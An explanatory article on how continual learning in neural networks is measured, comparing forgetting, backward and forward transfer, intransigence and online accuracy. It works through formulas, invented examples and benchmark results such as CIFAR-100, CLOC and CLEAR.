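# Measuring continual learning: why forgetting alone is not enough

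## Continual learning and the numbers used to describe it

Continual learning, also called lifelong or incremental learning, is the training or adaptation of a single machine-learning system on data that arrive in sequence and whose distribution changes over time. People learn this way routinely, but artificial neural networks do it badly. A network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and training on new data moves those weights away from the values that suited the old data. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues supposed that the damage might be mild, because many small changes would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that it was drastic even after a little new training. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), the contrast with human memory led McCloskey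 and Cohen to call the effect "catastrophic". Companies that want a model to learn from new data still tend to retrain it from scratch on all the old and new data, at great expense.

Because continual learning research developed around the problem of forgetting, researchers often judge a method by how much the network forgets. But a network that learns little has little to forget, so many researchers want other measurements as well. Most of the disputed measures are calculated from one small table of test results.

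### A classifier taught in ten steps

CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images for each class. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) randomly divided the classes into ten groups of ten and trained an image classifier on one group after another. At each step the network had free access to the current group's 5,000 training images, but it could use earlier images only if the method being tested had stored them. After training on the last group, they tested the network on all ten.

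Each portion of the sequence is called an experience. *Avalanche* (2021), which describes a software library for such experiments, defines an experience as any set of one or more samples that can update the model. An experience with its own test set is a task. Here each experience is a separate task, though in general an experience can mix several tasks or return to an earlier one.

The simplest way to train on such a sequence is naive fine-tuning, which trains the network on each new group in turn and does nothing to preserve what it learned from earlier ones. When the network had to choose among all 100 classes, this gave a final accuracy of 7.7 per cent, averaged over the ten groups. A network that got 77 per cent of the last ten classes right and none of the other ninety would score the same. Joint training, which uses the data from all ten groups at once, gave 49.8 per cent. These two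 methods are the usual lower and upper baselines, and another method's score is hard to interpret without them.

"Joint" training, the upper baseline, can refer to two procedures. A network can train on all the data from the start, or it can go through the sequence and train at each step on all data seen so far. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) reports results for both on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. With ordinary supervised training, the two results were less than one point apart (75.2 and 74.3 per cent). With I-JEPA, a method that learns image features without labels, the gap was almost seven points (69.4 and 62.6 per cent).

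Methods meant to reduce forgetting fall between the baselines. One of them, replay, mixes stored examples from earlier experiences into current training, so the network minimises its error on new and old images together. With 100 stored images per class, replay reached 37.6 per cent in the same test.

Weight regularisation stores no images. It discourages changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reasoned that a large network has many settings of its weights that perform task A equally well, so a setting that also performs task B probably lies close to the one already found. While the network trains on B, EWC therefore minimises

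$$L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

The first term is the loss on task B, the measure of error that training reduces. The second is a penalty for moving each weight θᵢ away from aᵢ, its value after task A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for A. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum of the loss approximates how sharply the loss rises when that weight moves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues liken the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. The stiffness needs to vary, because when they gave every weight the same spring, the network kept much more of task A but could not learn task B properly.

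EWC remains one of the field's most popular methods. Van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the original paper does not detail how to compute the Fisher information, and that several different implementations are in use. On the ten groups of CIFAR-100, EWC scored 8.2 per cent, barely above naive fine-tuning.

### The same data in three settings

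That last figure would be misleading on its own, because the same ten groups can define three different problems, depending on what the network must infer at test time.

In the task-incremental setting the tester tells the network which group an image comes from, and the network chooses only among that group's ten classes. In the domain-incremental setting the possible answers are the same for every group, and the network does not know which group it faces. Recognising the same objects first indoors and then outdoors is a natural case. In the class-incremental setting the network must choose among all the classes of all the groups. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran each method in each setting, and the final average accuracies, in per cent, were these:

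| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

In the first column, EWC and replay perform equally well, and both come close to joint training. In the last column, EWC fails almost completely. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this is because the network is never trained to distinguish between classes from different tasks. It learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses, and EWC preserves both skills, but training never requires it to tell a cat from a cow. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its experiments, regularisation failed in the class-incremental setting even though the network started from a fixed,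 pretrained feature extractor whose features were good enough for the task.

More recent results make the failure look less absolute. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) corrects how EWC weighs importance and tests the result on class-incremental CIFAR-100. Across three versions of a sequence that starts with a large group of classes, the corrected method scored between 53 and 64 per cent, a large gain over the original's 20 to 33. A replay method, iCaRL, scored between 44 and 51. These figures average accuracy over the whole sequence, including the early stages when the network knows few classes, so they are not comparable with the 8.2 per cent above.

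The task-incremental column can also be misleading. Ten small separate networks, one per group, scored 76.8 per cent, slightly more than either EWC or replay, and separate networks cannot forget. Avoiding forgetting is easy in that setting, and the hard part is making one task help another.

### The accuracy matrix

A single final average doesn't show how accuracy on each task changed during training. To record this, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the network on all T tasks each time it finishes one, including tasks it has not yet met. The results form the accuracy matrix R, where R(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i.

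Take an invented case, learner A. It learns three tasks, each with ten possible answers, so that guessing scores 10 per cent. Its matrix is:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 15 | 12 |
| After training on task 2 | 75 | 92 | 20 |
| After training on task 3 | 66 | 78 | 93 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it. Entries below it are for tasks learned earlier, and entries above it are for tasks not yet learned. Learner A's accuracy on task 1, shown in the first column, drops from 90 to 75 and then to 66.

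Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

For learner A it is (66 + 78 + 93)/3 = 79.

Learning accuracy (LA), which Riemer and colleagues (2018) report in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, is the mean of the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{LA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{j,j}$$

This gives (90 + 92 + 93)/3, or 91.7.

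Backward transfer (BWT) is the mean change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the network learned them and the end of the sequence:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Learner A lost 24 points on task 1 and 14 on task 2, so its BWT is −19. A positive value would mean that later training had improved average performance on the earlier tasks.

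Forward transfer (FWT), in the original definition, compares accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it with the accuracy b of the same network at random initialisation:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

For learner A the two differences are 15 − 10 = 5 and 20 − 10 = 10, so FWT, their average, is 7.5. Other authors use "forward transfer" differently, for instance to mean how much better a network learns a new task once training on it begins.

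Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also published accuracy matrices from their experiments. In one experiment, a small network learned twenty versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Without protection against forgetting, accuracy on the first version fell from 78 per cent to 45 by the time the network had learned nineteen versions, and accuracy on the second fell from 79 to 29. Over the full sequence, ACC was 60.2, BWT −19.8 and FWT 0.9. An FWT near zero is expected here because learning one random shuffle doesn't help the network read another.

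These formulas are still in use. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the same ACC and BWT, and *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) applies all four measures to language models. However, the names do not always refer to the same formulas. Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), gives a later version in which ACC averages every entry on or below the diagonal, and BWT likewise counts the changes after every task. Under this version, the same test results would give Learner A an ACC of 82.3 and a BWT of −17.7.

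### When forgetting is not simply negative backward transfer

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a separate measure of forgetting. It starts from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task before the final stage:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

Learner A's best earlier scores on tasks 1 and 2 were 90 and 92, each reached right after training on that task. Its forgetting is therefore (24 + 14)/2 = 19, the same as its BWT with the sign reversed.

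Backward transfer (BWT) and forgetting differ in size when accuracy on a task keeps rising after the network has moved to the next one. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task that scores 0.7 when first learned, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as three more tasks follow. Backward transfer is −0.2, while forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak. Forgetting can never be smaller than −BWT, because its formula takes the maximum over a set of scores that always includes the one just after learning.

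Such late peaks do happen, particularly with replay. Buzzega and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, note that a network with stored examples can keep improving on an old task while it trains on a later one, especially if it had learned the old task poorly. Suppose learner A had scored 94 on task 1 after training on task 2, instead of the 75 in the matrix. Its forgetting would rise to 21, but ACC, learning accuracy, BWT and FWT would not change, because none of them uses that entry.

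A small change in the formula can also hide improvement. Under the 2018 definition, forgetting can be negative, and *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) treats negative values as positive backward transfer. *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* (2026), a benchmark for models that find sounding objects in video, includes the final score in the maximum. Forgetting then can't fall below zero, so a task that improved until the end gets the same value, zero, as one that held steady.

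### How the measures fit together

ACC, learning accuracy and BWT are not independent. Write the final accuracy on each task as its accuracy when first learned plus the change since then:

$$R_{T,j} = R_{j,j} + \left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Now average both sides over all T tasks. The left side becomes ACC and the first term on the right becomes learning accuracy. In the second term the last task contributes nothing, because no training follows it. The remaining T − 1 changes add up to (T − 1) × BWT, by the definition of BWT, and dividing by T gives

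$$\mathrm{ACC} = \mathrm{LA} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}$$

For learner A, 91.7 + (2/3)(−19) is 79, as it should be.

Final accuracy is what the network learned minus what it later lost, so networks that learned and forgot different amounts can have the same final accuracy. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi describe two learners, each trained on two tasks. One ends with 0 per cent on the first task and 100 on the second, and the other with 100 and 0, so both have an ACC of 50. If the first learner had mastered task 1 before losing it, its learning accuracy was 100 and its BWT was −100. If the second never lost anything, its learning accuracy was 50 and its BWT was 0. Measured by forgetting alone, the second learner is perfect, even though it never learned task 2.

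Real methods show a milder form of this. Riemer and colleagues trained networks on twenty tasks made by rotating the MNIST digits through different angles. They average the backward change over all twenty tasks, so the factor (T − 1)/T drops out and the columns simply add:

| Method | Learning accuracy | Backward change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 58.82 | −5.44 | 53.38 |
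| EWC | 78.38 | −20.42 | 57.96 |

EWC, a method designed to prevent forgetting, lost nearly four times as much accuracy as naive fine-tuning. Its final accuracy was still more than four points higher, because it had learned each task much better initially. Ranking the two methods by forgetting would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by final accuracy.

A reader can also use the identity to calculate learning accuracy when a paper reports only ACC and BWT. Forgetting alone is not enough to calculate either ACC or learning accuracy, because a learner that forgets 19 points may end at 79 per cent or at 30.

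### Outside the matrix

Every entry in R is a share of correct answers, so the matrix does not record the loss. A classifier whose confidence in the right class falls from 90 to 55 per cent still gives the right answer, so its accuracy does not change.

R also doesn't measure the resources a method uses, such as training time and memory. For their experiments on shuffled digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had to report training time in a separate table, which lists 11 seconds for naive fine-tuning and 179 for EWC. The replay method that did so well on CIFAR-100 kept 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, but R doesn't show how many it kept. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) adds total running time as a fifth measure, alongside accuracy, forgetting and the two kinds of transfer. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi put computation, energy use and the growth of stored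 data in a separate category, resource efficiency.

Finally, R has only one row per task, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes between tests. Accuracy on an old task could collapse early in training on a new one and recover before the next test. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested testing more often, at the extreme after every training example, which adds rows to the matrix and makes each column a learning curve.

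## The case for forgetting as the main measure

Researchers measured forgetting in neural networks long before they used accuracy matrices. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught simple addition to a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. They trained it on the "ones" problems (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and the same sums reversed) until it made no errors, then trained it on the "twos". *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the network got 57 per cent of the ones right after one pass through the twos, and 30 per cent after two. By 15 passes it got none right, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999).

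Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected that McCloskey and Cohen had overstated the problem, so they rebuilt the network and ran it five times. They removed the sums that appeared in both the ones set and the twos set, which left 16 problems in each. The average number of correct answers on the ones set still fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos set, and to 2.8 after five.

When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the addition problems together and drew from them at random, the same network learned every one. The network was therefore large enough for the task, and only the order of training made the difference.

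In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. As these networks learned more, they did not reliably get better at telling trained items from new ones, and sometimes got worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that began with some memories already in place, and none solved the problem.

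These researchers wanted to model human memory, but their networks forgot more abruptly than people do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen put through a similar procedure forgot it abruptly. French mentions a possible exception among animals. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8. They switched back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8, as if they had retained nothing of the first interval.

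### Why the loss needs its own measure

The contrast between mixed and sequential training is probably the best argument for putting forgetting first. A network can learn badly for many reasons unrelated to the order of training, such as too few units or examples, and ordinary machine learning already tests for those. Forgetting is the failure that sequential training adds. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned the twos readily, so a test on new material alone would not have revealed a problem. Methods such as EWC and replay are meant to prevent forgetting, and measuring it is the direct way to find out whether they do.

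French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability–plasticity problem. A learning system needs plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep what it has learned. Any measure that adds the two can hide a failure in one. Suppose a company tests a model on four skills before and after an update. The scores are 90, 90, 30 and 30 per cent before the update, and 30, 30, 90 and 90 per cent after it. The average is 60 per cent both times, although the model has lost two skills and gained two others.

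The same objection applies to forgetting when it is also an average. After twenty tasks, a learner that has dropped from 95 per cent to zero on one of the nineteen earlier tasks and held steady on the rest has an average forgetting of 95/19, or 5 points. So does a learner that has lost 5 points on every earlier task. This argument therefore really supports reporting the drop on each task, with the mean as a summary.

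Forgetting also harms people who already use the model. They chose it for what it could already do, and they may have built other work on it. An update that teaches the model nothing new leaves them no worse off, but they are worse off if it destroys an old ability, and they may not find out until they next need it. This is a reason to count a point lost on an old task more heavily than a point not gained on a new one. The argument is weaker where users can stay on the old version, and it does not justify ignoring new learning altogether, since a model that never changes would get a perfect score for forgetting.

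### Forgetting as self-inconsistency

All the measures so far compare test scores from before and after later training. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that this comparison mixes two effects. Training on a second task can erase some of what a network knew about the first, and it can also teach the network something that helps with the first. If the loss lowers the score by 10 points and the help raises it by 10, the score doesn't change, and backward transfer and forgetting are both measured as zero. A learner can also lose knowledge without any immediate change in its performance. And not every change of belief counts as forgetting, because good evidence should change a learner's beliefs.

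Their way of separating the effects is to remove the new information and see whether the learner changes anyway. At some point in training, they record the learner's predictions. They then have it generate data from those predictions. A classifier that gives an image a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat, for example, labels it "cat" 70 per cent of the time. (Most classifiers can't generate images, so the images themselves come from elsewhere, such as a validation set.) The learner trains on its own labels for k steps, as though they were real. Since the labels came from the learner, they contain nothing it did not already have, and on average the training should leave its predictions where they were. If it does not, the update itself has lost something. Sanati and colleagues call the size of the change the propensity to forget:

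$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\left(q \,\|\, q_k^*\right)$$

Here q is the learner's distribution of predictions about the future at time t, q*ₖ is the average distribution after the learner trains on its own output for k steps, and D measures how far apart two distributions are.

A coin makes the idea easier to follow. Suppose a learner has counted three heads and two tails, and predicts heads with a probability equal to the share of heads so far, which is 60 per cent. Let it generate one flip and learn from it. Heads would raise the estimate to 4/6 and tails would lower it to 3/6. Heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, so the average is

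$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

and the prediction has not moved. Now take a cruder learner that also starts at 60 per cent but goes back to 50 whenever it sees tails, and ignores heads. Its average after one flip is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56 per cent. It has drifted towards ignorance without meeting any new evidence. (The full definition compares predictions about the whole future, where this example checks only the next flip.)

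The first learner is Bayesian, meaning it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. Sanati and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner's propensity to forget is always zero, even when its model of the world is wrong. Such a learner changes its parameters with every observation, so a change in parameters is not in itself forgetting. In their line-fitting example, learners receive the same four data points in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner ends with the same predictions in every order. The order does affect the predictions of a learner trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, and of one that only approximates the Bayesian calculation.

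Their experiments with neural networks are small. One network learned to classify points from two interlocking crescents, one class after the other, and its propensity to forget jumped when the class changed, as expected. But forgetting was also above zero, and kept fluctuating, in networks trained on regression, classification and data generation with no change in the data. In a reinforcement-learning agent that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, forgetting rose and fell with the agent's training error.

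The most important result for choosing a measure comes from a regression task. Sanati and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the network and, separately, its momentum, which sets how far each weight update continues in the direction of earlier ones. They measured training efficiency by how quickly the training loss fell. Networks that forgot more trained faster up to a point and more slowly beyond it, so the most efficient networks were not those that forgot least. They suggest that a learner with limited capacity has to discard some old information to make room for new information, but becomes unstable if it discards too much.

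This is an association, and changing momentum or size affects training in other ways besides forgetting. The efficiency score is also based on the loss on current training data, so it doesn't measure whether these networks were better at anything they had learned earlier. Even so, the finding suggests that less forgetting is not always better. The paper makes a good case that forgetting is a basic property of learning and worth measuring even when the data never change.

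The new measure also cannot replace the old one, because it estimates how much a learner tends to forget under a given update rule, averaged over data the learner generates for itself. To find out whether a model still recognises the images from task 1, researchers have to test it on those images. They also cannot compare the new measure's absolute values across different kinds of problem, and a learner that ignores all new data gets a perfect score of zero.

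### Judging a learner by what comes next

Some researchers doubt that performance on old tasks should count. If the world keeps changing, a deployed model will receive new data, and its accuracy on last year's data may not matter. On this view, the natural test is accuracy on the next portion of the data stream.

Cai, Sener and Koltun used such a test in 2021 on CLOC, a sequence of about 39 million photographs from the website Flickr, in the order in which they arrived. The model has to say where in the world each photograph was taken, choosing from just over 700 regions. Every small batch serves first as a test and then as training data. The running score is called online accuracy:

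$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{f_t(x_{t+1}) = y_{t+1}\}$$

In this formula, fₜ is the model after t steps, xₜ₊₁ is the next photograph, and yₜ₊₁ is its correct label. Each term in the sum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula does not measure accuracy on earlier data, although Cai and colleagues also tested their trained models on historical photographs.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, apply the same idea to longer periods. They sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 by date and cut the sequence into eleven equal parts. For ten of these they collected 3,300 labelled images each, in the same eleven classes every time: ten subjects whose appearance changes over the years, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and a background class. A model trains on one period, takes its test on the next, and then trains on that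 one too. Next-domain accuracy is the average of these scores over N periods:

$$\text{Next-domain accuracy} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_{i,i+1}$$

These are the entries just above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the same entries for forward transfer, but they subtracted an untrained network's score, which this measure does not do. Learner A from the earlier example would get (15 + 20)/2, or 17.5 per cent.

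Lin and colleagues prefer this test for two reasons. First, the usual procedure takes its training and test images from the same period, so it overstates how well a model will work on later images. A model trained on the first period scored about 90 per cent on that period and 82 per cent on the tenth. Second, each test set later becomes training data, so the model can train on all 3,300 images per period instead of the 2,310 left by the usual split. For a replay method trained from scratch, this raised next-domain accuracy from 75.6 to 78.1 per cent.

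This leaves no unused images to test for forgetting. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation because, in a true stream, performance on an "outdated" task may matter less than performance on the current one.

CLEAR's own results under the usual procedure show very little forgetting, even with training only on recent images. One experiment used a simple classifier on top of fixed, pretrained image features, and trained it only on a memory that held the newest images, one period's worth at a time. The classifier scored 91.6 per cent on the period it had just learned and 91.7 on earlier periods, whereas naive fine-tuning, a similar method, forgot almost everything in the class-incremental test on CIFAR-100. When the memory held an even sample from all the periods so far, accuracy on the earlier ones was slightly lower, at 90.6. This is probably because every class appears in every period, so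 training on today's cameras also teaches a model most of what it needs to recognise old ones.

### A high score without looking at the photographs

Online accuracy has a more serious weakness than failing to measure what a model retains from earlier data. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could score highly without learning to recognise anything. They used CLOC and a second stream, CGLM, made up of 460,000 dated photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes.

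Their "blind" classifier ignores the photographs and predicts whichever label was most common among the last few examples. On CGLM it did best by repeating the previous label, which was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for random guessing. On CLOC, using the last ten labels, it reached 17 per cent. For comparison, *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) puts the accuracy of conventional training on shuffled CLOC data at between 10 and 20 per cent on held-out images. The blind classifier succeeds because neighbouring photographs often share a label, presumably because people upload several pictures of one place together.

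Hammoud and colleagues then built a real network, OverAdapt, to exploit these runs of labels. They kept its pretrained image features fixed and trained only the last layer, always on the most recent examples. To measure what it retained, they tested the final model on held-out images from the whole stream. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of a network whose layers were all trained on examples drawn evenly from everything seen so far.

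| Training method | CGLM, online | CGLM, retained | CLOC, online | CLOC, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt (newest examples) | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Even sample of past examples | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt had far higher online accuracy on both streams, beating the best existing method by more than 30 points on CGLM, but by the end it had forgotten nearly everything. The two networks also differed in their trained layers and pretrained features, but the choice of training examples accounts for most of the gap. When Hammoud and colleagues trained every layer of a network on only the newest examples, it still scored 78 per cent online on CGLM and retained 7 per cent.

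Their remedy, near-future accuracy, leaves a gap between training and testing. The model is tested S examples further on:

$$\mathbf{1}\{f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\}$$

The gap has to be long enough to break up the runs of labels, but short enough that the world has not changed much. They lengthened it until the blind classifier did no better than chance, which took 256 examples on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. With the gap in place, networks trained on the newest examples lost about 70 points on CGLM and fell behind those trained on an even sample of the past, which scored about the same as before.

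When labels come in runs and the correct label for each example arrives before the next example, a service that exploits the runs will be right more often, and a defender of online accuracy could fairly count those predictions as real successes. In most uses, nobody supplies labels that quickly, so a model that repeats the last label has no label to repeat. Online accuracy is supposed to measure whether a model has adapted to a change in what things look like, and it is weak evidence of that even when labels do arrive in time.

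The runs of labels were partly expected. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* notes that Cai and colleagues used a version of the stream with some short-term correlations removed. More recent papers evaluate models on the unfiltered stream.

Hammoud and colleagues also used near-future accuracy to compare five existing methods. When each could make several updates per batch, the best on both streams was designed for ordinary continual learning, with no special provision for fast adaptation. It scored 38 per cent on near-future CGLM images and retained 77 per cent on past ones. Methods that retained more generally also did better on the near future, and Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation are closely linked. If what a model keeps from the past helps it with what comes next, forgetting old tasks matters even to someone who cares only about the future.

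However, near-future accuracy and retention are not linked closely enough for one measure to replace the other. In a further test on CGLM, one network was trained on batches that were half newest examples and half an even sample of the past. It was almost as accurate on near-future examples as a network trained on the even sample alone, but it retained less. Measuring only near-future accuracy would not have revealed the difference in retention.

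### When old data come back

Much of this dispute depends on whether old data return, and researchers on each side have tended to use data that suit their own measure. When the classes of CIFAR-100 arrive in ten separate groups, no group returns during training. Next-domain accuracy would make no sense there, because a network that has to choose among all the classes cannot identify one it hasn't been trained on. The old classes return only in the final test, so forgetting is the obvious thing to measure. In CLEAR, all the classes return in every period, and there is hardly any forgetting.

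The two groups therefore have different habits. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) criticizes work on replay methods for streams, even recent surveys, for looking only at forgetting and final accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues object that methods for naturally ordered streams have neglected retention.

CGLM lies between these cases. A landmark can disappear from the stream and return later, in different weather or from another angle. In Hammoud and colleagues' example, a model that has kept what it learned from old pictures of the Eiffel Tower should find new ones easier to recognize. A test on future data therefore reflects forgetting, but only in proportion to how often old landmarks return. If one photograph in a hundred shows a landmark that last appeared long ago, forgetting all such landmarks lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. That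 may be the right weight for holiday pictures, but it would be far too little for a rare disease or an unusual machine fault, where only a separate test of the old material would show the loss.

How much forgetting matters also depends on whether the model can relearn. After Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network had spent 40 passes on the twos, it got 12.5 per cent of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones mixed with new problems, the threes. It got 86.3 per cent of the ones right after three passes through the mixed set and 97.5 per cent after five. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, so it had kept something from the earlier training. This sort of forgetting is a minor, short-lived problem if plenty of old data return with correct answers and there is time to train on them. But the 12.5 per cent score is the relevant one if the model must get each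 old case right the first time it reappears.

A retention test can be limited to the part of the past that is still useful. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) reports online accuracy alongside what it calls information retention, the final model's average accuracy on unseen test examples from the last h steps of the stream. Increasing h extends the test from recent data back to the start of the stream. A researcher choosing h has to decide how old data can be and still be likely to return.

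## The case for measuring learning and transfer as well

A learner can also get a perfect score for forgetting by learning badly. In a second invented case, learner B trains on the same three tasks as learner A. It reaches 60 per cent accuracy on the first task, 58 on the second and 59 on the third, and these figures never change afterwards.

| | Accuracy when first learned | Accuracy at the end | BWT | ACC |
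|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 90, 92, 93 | 66, 78, 93 | −19 | 79 |
| Learner B | 60, 58, 59 | 60, 58, 59 | 0 | 59 |

A finishes with a higher score than B on every task, even task 1, where A lost 24 points. Someone choosing between the finished models would therefore have no reason to pick B, although B is the better learner when judged only by forgetting.

Real methods can behave like B. EWC does if λ, the constant that scales its penalty, is so large that the network barely changes after the first task. The problem is visible in average accuracy here, because B's ACC is 20 points below A's. But without A for comparison, a reader couldn't tell whether 59 per cent was a poor result or the best any network could do on three hard tasks.

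### Intransigence

Chaudhry and colleagues supplied a standard of comparison in the same paper as their measure of forgetting. They call a network's inability to learn a new task intransigence, and define it for task k as

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

The term with two subscripts is the learner's accuracy on task k just after training on it, which is the diagonal entry of the accuracy matrix. The starred term is a reference network's accuracy on the same task after joint training on the data from tasks 1 to k. If the reference network scores 95 per cent on task 3, intransigence on that task is 2 percentage points for learner A and 36 for learner B.

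They tested several methods on the MNIST digits, split into five tasks of two digits each, in the class-incremental setting. One method, Path Integral (PI), penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does, but measures importance by how much each weight helped reduce the loss during training. The table gives forgetting and intransigence in percentage points, with intransigence measured on the last task.

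| Method | Forgetting | Intransigence | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 62 | 29 | 38.0 |
| PI | 11 | 80 | 57.6 |
| PI with 10 stored images per class | 24 | 5 | 78.7 |

Storing a few images more than doubled PI's forgetting but raised its final accuracy by 21 points, because the network could now learn the new digits. A researcher who compared the two versions by forgetting alone would choose the less accurate one.

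Intransigence also has weaknesses. It requires a jointly trained reference, which can take a lot of computation, though Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximation when it does. A network can also reduce its intransigence by forgetting earlier tasks. On CIFAR-100, naive fine-tuning beat the reference by 6 points on the last ten classes, although its final accuracy over all 100 classes was only 10.2 per cent. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative intransigence as a sign that earlier tasks helped, but here the network more likely did well because it had forgotten the other ninety classes and so no longer confused the new ones with them. The reference still had to tell all 100 apart.

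### Three meanings of forward transfer

People expect experience to make new things easier to learn, and forward transfer is supposed to measure this. Researchers use the name for several different quantities, which can disagree even about whether the effect is positive. Suppose a continual learner has finished task 1 and trains on task 2 for four rounds, and a new network trains on task 2 alone for the same time. Both tasks have ten possible answers. Their test accuracies on task 2, in per cent, are:

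| Rounds of training on task 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learner | 10 | 70 | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| New network | 10 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition uses accuracy before any training on the task. Both networks start at 10 per cent, so forward transfer is zero.

Another definition compares the continual learner's accuracy after training on a task with that of a new network trained on that task alone. The continual learner ends at 88 per cent and the new network at 90, so forward transfer is −2 points. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, describe accuracy after training as the usual basis for measuring transfer, though not every paper subtracts a reference accuracy.

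A third definition takes the whole learning curve into account. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, use

$$\mathrm{FT} = \frac{A_{\text{continual}} - A_{\text{new}}}{1 - A_{\text{new}}}$$

where each A is the area under a learning curve for the task, divided by the length of training. One curve belongs to the continual learner and the other to a new network trained from scratch. Dividing by the remaining room for improvement makes 1 the highest possible value. In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.72 and 0.60, so forward transfer is (0.72 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.3.

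The same learner has therefore transferred nothing, done slight harm, or helped a good deal. The definitions suit different uses. Accuracy before training matters if the model has to handle a new task with no examples, but it reveals little when each task has its own output layer, because that layer is still untrained. Accuracy after training matters when data are plentiful and only the finished model counts. The area matters when training is slow or mistakes during it are costly. It also depends on how long training lasts. If both networks stayed at their final accuracies, the continual learner's early lead would be used up after another 24 rounds, and forward transfer would then turn negative. (Tests of language-model agents use a related comparison, between a system that keeps its experience and one reset before each problem, and call the difference gain.)

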